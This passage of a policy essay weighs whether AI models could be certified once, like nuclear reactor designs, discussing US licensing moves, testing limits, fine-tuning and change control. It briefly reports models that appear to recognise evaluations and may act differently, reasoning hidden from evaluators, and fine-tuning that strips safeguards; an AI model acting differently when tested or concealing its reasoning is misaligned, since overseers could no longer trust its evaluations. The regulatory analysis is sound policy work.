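A spending threshold can also miss a dangerous model that a small company builds cheaply, perhaps by modifying one that anyone can download. Salvador cites an estimate that the cost of training a model with the capabilities implied by the 10^26 threshold would fall from more than $150 million in 2024 to $1 million by 2028. If the estimate is even roughly right, a rule aimed at the biggest spenders would cover the first models with new capabilities but not the cheaper models that later match them.

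### Regulating each use

Supporters of use-based regulation would regulate what people do with a model rather than the model itself. Developers could experiment without a license, and agencies could apply what they know about their own fields. The FDA, for example, had approved more than 800 medical devices that use AI by May 2024. A regulator reviewing a particular use can also examine the people, tools and safeguards involved, which a developer may know little about when it releases a model. However, the same model could go through a separate review in every regulated field.

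Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that regulating how AI is used can burden the industry more than regulating models does. They point to the European Union's AI Act and similar bills in US states. The cost falls first on businesses that want to use AI, but if it discourages them, developers lose customers.

Salvador instead objects that some of the worst risks arise before there is any use to regulate. A foreign government could steal a newly trained model before anyone had built an application on it. A developer could also use a powerful model internally, where no regulator of medical devices or banking would see it. These are good reasons not to rely on use-based rules alone, but such rules are still needed, because certifying the hospital's model would not establish whether the hospital had connected it safely to patient records.

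### What the US government does now

The United States has no statute requiring approval of AI models, but in 2026 its government began to influence when and to whom companies release them. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2. According to Reddy's *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, the order directed national security agencies to build a classified test of models' cyber capabilities and to design a framework through which developers could voluntarily ask whether an unreleased model qualified for special treatment. Under that framework, the government would get access to top models up to 30 days before release.

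The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting", as quoted in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. Just Security, a law and policy publication, argued that the administration could not lawfully have imposed such a system without a statute authorizing it.

Ten days later, on June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. According to the Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, the government had banned foreigners from using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic restored the models on July 1. On June 26, OpenAI confirmed that it would first release GPT-5.6 only to organizations vetted by the government. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that such a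 process should not become "the long-term default".

That same day, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described the result as an involuntary approval regime in practice. Lawfare reached a similar conclusion in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026), as did the Center for American Progress in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. The Information reported in November that officials were still refusing to release details.

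"Licensing" fairly describes the government's leverage, but a license normally comes with published criteria and a decision the holder can rely on. In June, Axios' *AI+ Government* described the administration's approach as a series of case-by-case interventions without clear rules. The government appears to review models one at a time, and the withdrawal of Fable 5 showed that it may intervene again after release. The classified test could still lead to a more orderly system, as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights suggests, because a formal system would need a way to measure when a model has become dangerous.

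Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that would require leading developers to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside the company. The government could block risky training, and a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The law would supervise companies as well as check particular models, and the evaluators would review safety continuously instead of relying on a single approval.

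David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The charge is that established companies would shape the rules to protect themselves from competitors. They could benefit even without shaping the rules, because companies that submit many products for approval tend to get faster decisions and be asked for less evidence, as Salvador notes. Salvador proposes offsetting this advantage with subsidies for smaller developers, possibly paid for by fees on the companies seeking approval.

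## Whether one approval could cover many AI deployments

A regulator could review an AI model once and let every hospital or bank that deploys it rely on the result, as a utility relies on a reactor's design certification. The case for doing so rests on four premises:

1. A regulator can establish in advance that a fixed design is safe.
2. It can set limits beforehand on the conditions of use.
3. It can sort later changes by their effect on safety.
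4. Customers use the approved design often enough, and for long enough, to repay the review.

American reactors have met the first three conditions fairly well but have mostly failed to meet the last, since six of the seven certified designs have no plant in the United States. A popular AI model has plenty of customers but faces other difficulties, the first of which is showing that it is safe.

### Showing that a design is safe

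An AI model is easier to copy exactly than a reactor. It consists largely of weights, the numbers it acquires in training, which a computer can copy perfectly. An inspector with access to a customer's files could compute a short digital fingerprint of the weights and quickly confirm that they match the certified ones. By comparison, NRC inspectors spent more than 50,000 hours directly inspecting two reactor units at Vogtle.

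Most customers, though, use a model over the internet and don't have its weights, so they depend on the developer to disclose changes. *Silent Updates* (2026) examines whether outsiders can match the model a provider is running to a published safety evaluation, and whether the provider repeats the evaluation after an update. A certification rule could require providers to make that match possible and to repeat the evaluation after updates.

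Matching weights prove that a customer has the model the regulator reviewed, but the regulator also has to know how that model will behave. Reactor engineers can calculate how much heat a core gives off after shutdown and whether the cooling system will remove it, then check the calculation by experiment. Nobody can work out a large language model's behavior from its weights in this way. Lohn (2020), in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, draws a similar contrast between AI and ordinary software for automatic braking. With ordinary software, a designer decides how the car will respond and a reviewer can read the code, whereas an AI system makes that decision on the road, after certification.

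Some neural networks are small enough to check completely. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) studied simplified systems for avoiding collisions between aircraft. One of them chooses among five advisories, such as a strong left turn, from a few measurements of the other plane's position and course. The researchers divided the possible inputs into a grid and compared the network's answer with the correct one at every point. The best networks got at least 97% right, and a lookup table supplied the remaining answers, so the combined system was correct at every grid point. This worked because the inputs were limited and the researchers already had the right answers. A chatbot accepts any text, and often nobody has a list of right answers to check its output against.

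For a large model, the regulator has to rely mainly on tests. Suppose it wants 95% confidence that a model causes serious harm in no more than one request in a million. A model that fails exactly that often has a probability of (1 − 0.000001)^n of passing n independent tests, which drops to 5% when n is about three million. The regulator would therefore need about three million test requests in a row without a failure. A computer could run that many, but the result would hold only for requests drawn from the same mix as the tests. A new customer sends a different mix, and an attacker looks for requests that the tests missed.

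Unlike a reactor pump, an AI model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently. Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model's internal representations appear to largely distinguish evaluations from real use, though the company has seen only modest effects on behavior so far.

Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, might one day give regulators something closer to an engineering analysis, but for now its leading groups have set less ambitious goals. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes how Anthropic's team moved away from its long-term goal of fully understanding neural networks, toward work that could help safety within 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Lindsey also reports that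 Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which leaves evaluators less reasoning to read.

Regulators often approve products they don't fully understand. The FDA approves drugs based on trials, sometimes before anyone knows exactly how they work, and the NRC requires reasonable assurance of safety instead of proof. These precedents support approving an AI model based on test results, but not treating those results as settled for years. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behavior from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. The change is small, but a certificate with strong issue finality would have kept the earlier judgment in place.

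### Limiting the conditions of use

A reactor vendor assumes a maximum earthquake and wind speed, and a site either falls within those limits or doesn't. An AI developer could likewise specify who may use a model, which tools it may operate and which filters must stay on. Anthropic already releases one underlying model under two sets of conditions, as *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, but organizations must apply for access to Mythos. A regulator could certify each version for its own group of users.

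One approval is hard to apply to many AI deployments because small changes to a model's setup can greatly alter what it can do. A model that gives bad advice about a server becomes more dangerous once it has the server's password. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) warns that new tools and new scaffolding, the software that lets a model work through a task in steps, can invalidate earlier safety evidence. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) adds revised prompts, new types of request and changes in how people review the output. A reactor site can change too, but an AI deployment can change within an afternoon, for example when a hospital rewrites its instructions to a model.

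A regulator can exclude these changes from the approval instead of trying to predict them all. It might certify a model to summarize patient records for hospital staff, with no internet access and no power to alter the records. A hospital that wanted to use the model outside those limits would need a further review. Broader conditions would let more customers use the approval but require more evidence, as with the site conditions assumed in a reactor design. No one could test a general-purpose model for everything that a certificate for "any lawful use" would cover.

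The further review need not repeat all the earlier work. According to *When benchmark inferences do not compose*, evaluators can often reuse task definitions, scoring procedures and evidence about unchanged parts of a system. That would allow a split much like the one in Part 52, with the certificate covering the model's capabilities and built-in safeguards, and the hospital's own review covering its tools, staff and records.

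### Sorting changes

The NRC sorts changes mainly by the part of the design they affect. This produced some silly results even with reactors, such as the paperwork over compressed air at Vogtle. With AI, even identifying the affected part is hard, because further training can alter weights throughout the model.

The European Union's rules for a modified AI model depend on who modified it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), reproduced by PPC Land (2025), treat everything the original developer does after starting the main training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. The developer must keep its documentation current and, for the most capable models, keep assessing the risks. Another company that modifies the model becomes the provider of a new one only if it significantly changes the model's generality,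 capabilities or systemic risk.

The Commission's rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the threshold would be 10^25. If the modifier can't learn or estimate the original figure, the threshold for a model with systemic risk is fixed at a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24. The Commission acknowledged that few modifications would currently exceed the threshold. It also says in its *General FAQ* that the guidelines are not legally binding.

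This rule determines who has legal duties, and it makes some sense for that purpose, but it would work badly for deciding which changes are safe. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites earlier findings that fine-tuning on as few as 100 harmless examples can severely weaken a model's safeguards. Fine-tuning on so few examples takes a tiny fraction of the computing power used to train the original model.

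Fine-tuning doesn't always do this. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, trained four small open models on five ordinary datasets, including school mathematics and science questions. They tried four training settings and saved each model after each of five passes through the data. They then gave the models 1,840 unsafe requests and had another AI model judge the answers. Safety generally got worse in the first two passes and recovered later. By the end, the smallest model gave more harmful answers on average than before fine-tuning, the two largest were about as safe as before, and the fourth was safer.

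Some of the apparent harm came from how it was measured. Models trained on multiple-choice questions sometimes answered a dangerous request with a single letter, and the judge marked many of these useless replies as unsafe. Results also depended on whether the researchers counted harmful answers or failures to refuse. *SafeTune* (2026) likewise found that the loss of safeguards varied substantially between models and subjects. These experiments used small models, so the size of the effect may differ in the largest ones. But they give a regulator good reason not to approve a modification without review just because it was small or well meant.

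The FDA has a more promising approach for medical devices that use AI. Under its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer can describe in its first application the changes it plans, how it will develop and test them, and what effects it expects. The FDA reviews the plan with the device, and the manufacturer can then make those changes without a new submission. If a change fails its acceptance criteria, the FDA recommends that the manufacturer record the failure and not use the change, as *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) notes.

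The EU has a similar rule for high-risk AI systems, which it regulates separately from general-purpose models. According to *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026), an unplanned change that affects a system's compliance, or a change to its intended purpose, creates a "new" system that needs a new assessment. The provider doesn't need a new assessment for changes it planned and assessed at the start.

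Planned changes are easiest to judge when a product has one job. A device that looks for tumors can be tested on the same scans before and after retraining. A general-purpose model has thousands of jobs, and a change meant for one can affect another. *Where Did the Update Go?* (2026) gives the example of a medical update that also changes a tenth of a model's legal answers. If the new answers are right as often as the old ones, an accuracy test will miss the change. The study found such changes in updates to its two main models and in ten public fine-tunes.

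Its remedy is to have the operator declare in advance which requests an update should affect, then compare the old and new models' answers to all other requests, which doesn't require knowing the correct answers. A regulator could build this into a change plan, but the comparison only detects that behavior has changed, and a sample of ordinary requests could miss a rare and dangerous one.

### Repaying the review

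A reactor certification now lasts 40 years. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Revising the Duration of Design Certifications* (2025) estimated that the longer term would save the agency and industry $56.7 million over 65 years. Westinghouse can offer the AP1000 under its existing certification until February 2046.

Developers replace AI models within months. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 is dated June 9, and the company released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and Fable 5.2 on November 9. If certifying Fable 5 had taken the eight months that the main steps of a federal rulemaking can require, the approval would have arrived in February 2027, after both newer models were out. Performance also rose quickly on the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced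 the index in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), the best agent scored 2.5%. Opus 5.5 scored about 21% and Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, according to Anthropic's November announcement.

But a short life matters less if many customers use the model at once. Let C be the cost of certifying a model, D the cost of fully reviewing one deployment, and d the cost of the smaller review that a deployment still needs if the model is certified. Certifying once is cheaper if there are more than C ÷ (D − d) deployments. If C were $50 million, D $60,000 and d $10,000 (invented figures), the break-even point would be 1,000 deployments. A widely used model could plausibly pass that in its first weeks. NuScale, by contrast, had no plants to spread the cost of its application over.

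Older models can also stay useful. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, judged that Fable 5.2 would not be noticeably better than Opus 5.5 for most purposes. A hospital summarizing records might keep a certified model for two years. Companies that want help with the hardest problems would want newer models sooner, and regulators understand the risks of those models least. The review could be worthwhile, but only if it took weeks rather than the years reactor vendors expect.

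### The same flaw everywhere

One risk of standardization is that a defect in the approved design is present in every copy. In late 2021 the French utility EDF, whose reactors were built in large standard series, found corrosion cracks in emergency cooling pipes at its Civaux plant. It shut both reactors there and two more of the same design at Chooz, and later found cracks in reactors of another series. In 2022 French nuclear output fell to its lowest level in more than thirty years, partly because of maintenance that EDF had put off during the pandemic.

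Standard designs also helped EDF respond. It traced much of the cracking to the layout of the pipes, which differed between series, so it could focus on replacing pipes at the 16 reactors with the most vulnerable layouts. If each plant had had its own design, EDF would have learned much less about the others from a crack at Civaux.

Lohn describes a similar tradeoff between AI systems and human operators. People differ, so they are somewhat less likely to all fail in the same way, but nobody can afford to test each person in depth. The cost of thorough testing can be spread across identical AI systems, but those systems can also fail together. A trick that defeats a certified model at one hospital will probably work at other hospitals that use the same model.

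A developer that runs a model on its own computers can correct it for every customer within days, whereas EDF had to cut and weld pipe at one reactor after another. The developer can't recall copies that people have downloaded, however. Attackers also act faster than corrosion develops, and could use a newly found weakness against thousands of customers on the same day. I think the ability to correct hosted models quickly is enough to justify standard approvals for them, provided that developers report incidents promptly and the regulator can suspend an approval. Every customer would lose the model at once if the regulator did so.

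### A hypothetical model and its certificate

Suppose a regulator certifies a model for summarizing patient records. The certificate covers the weights, a set of safety filters and the conditions of use. Only hospital staff may use the model, and it can read records but not change them. The certificate also includes a plan for routine updates. One hospital has already deployed the model.

If a second hospital deployed the certified model unchanged, a Part 52-style rule would require nothing further for the model itself, so the hospital could not be required to prove again that the model's safeguards work. It would still have to show that its own setup met the certified conditions, just as a utility must show that its site fits a certified reactor design.

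If the second hospital lets the model order medication, the certificate needs an *amendment*. The weights are the same, but a mistake that once produced a bad summary could now give a patient the wrong drug. The regulator could reuse its evidence about the model and test how it orders medication. Adding a second read-only database might require only a notice, if the certificate allowed for it. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) makes a similar distinction for robots. It suggests targeted tests for minor changes and a renewed evaluation when a robot gains more physical authority.

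**The developer fine-tunes the model for safety.** Staff have been tricking the model into revealing the records of patients they aren't treating, and the developer trains it to refuse. The developer would only need to file a *notice* with test results if the update plan covered this kind of change and the new version passed the agreed tests. Otherwise it would need an amendment, because safety training can also change the model's other behavior. For an urgent flaw, the rule could let the developer release the fix before review and restore the old version if the fix failed review.

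**The developer releases the weights, and other people modify them.** The release would need a new certification, because anyone could run the model without its filters and for any purpose, and the original conditions would no longer limit its use. The regulator would have to ask whether the model was safe to release even if people removed its safeguards. The certificate would not cover modified copies, so a hospital that wanted to use one would need a new certification for it. The regulator could not review them all. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) found about 2,700 tagged derivatives of just four small open models.

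A stronger model that replaces a certified one also needs a new certification, even if it belongs to the same model family. Its new abilities may create dangers that the old tests didn't cover, and some of its safeguards may be weaker. Claude Sonnet 5, for instance, improved on Sonnet 4.6 on most of Anthropic's alignment measures but was slightly more susceptible to harmful instructions from the businesses deploying it. The regulator could reuse many of its test procedures, but not the old results.

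The first model's certificate would remain valid, so the hospitals could keep using that model while the regulator reviewed its successor. But the hospitals only rent access to the model, unlike a utility that owns its reactor. If the developer switched the model off, the hospitals could no longer use it, even though its certificate was still valid.
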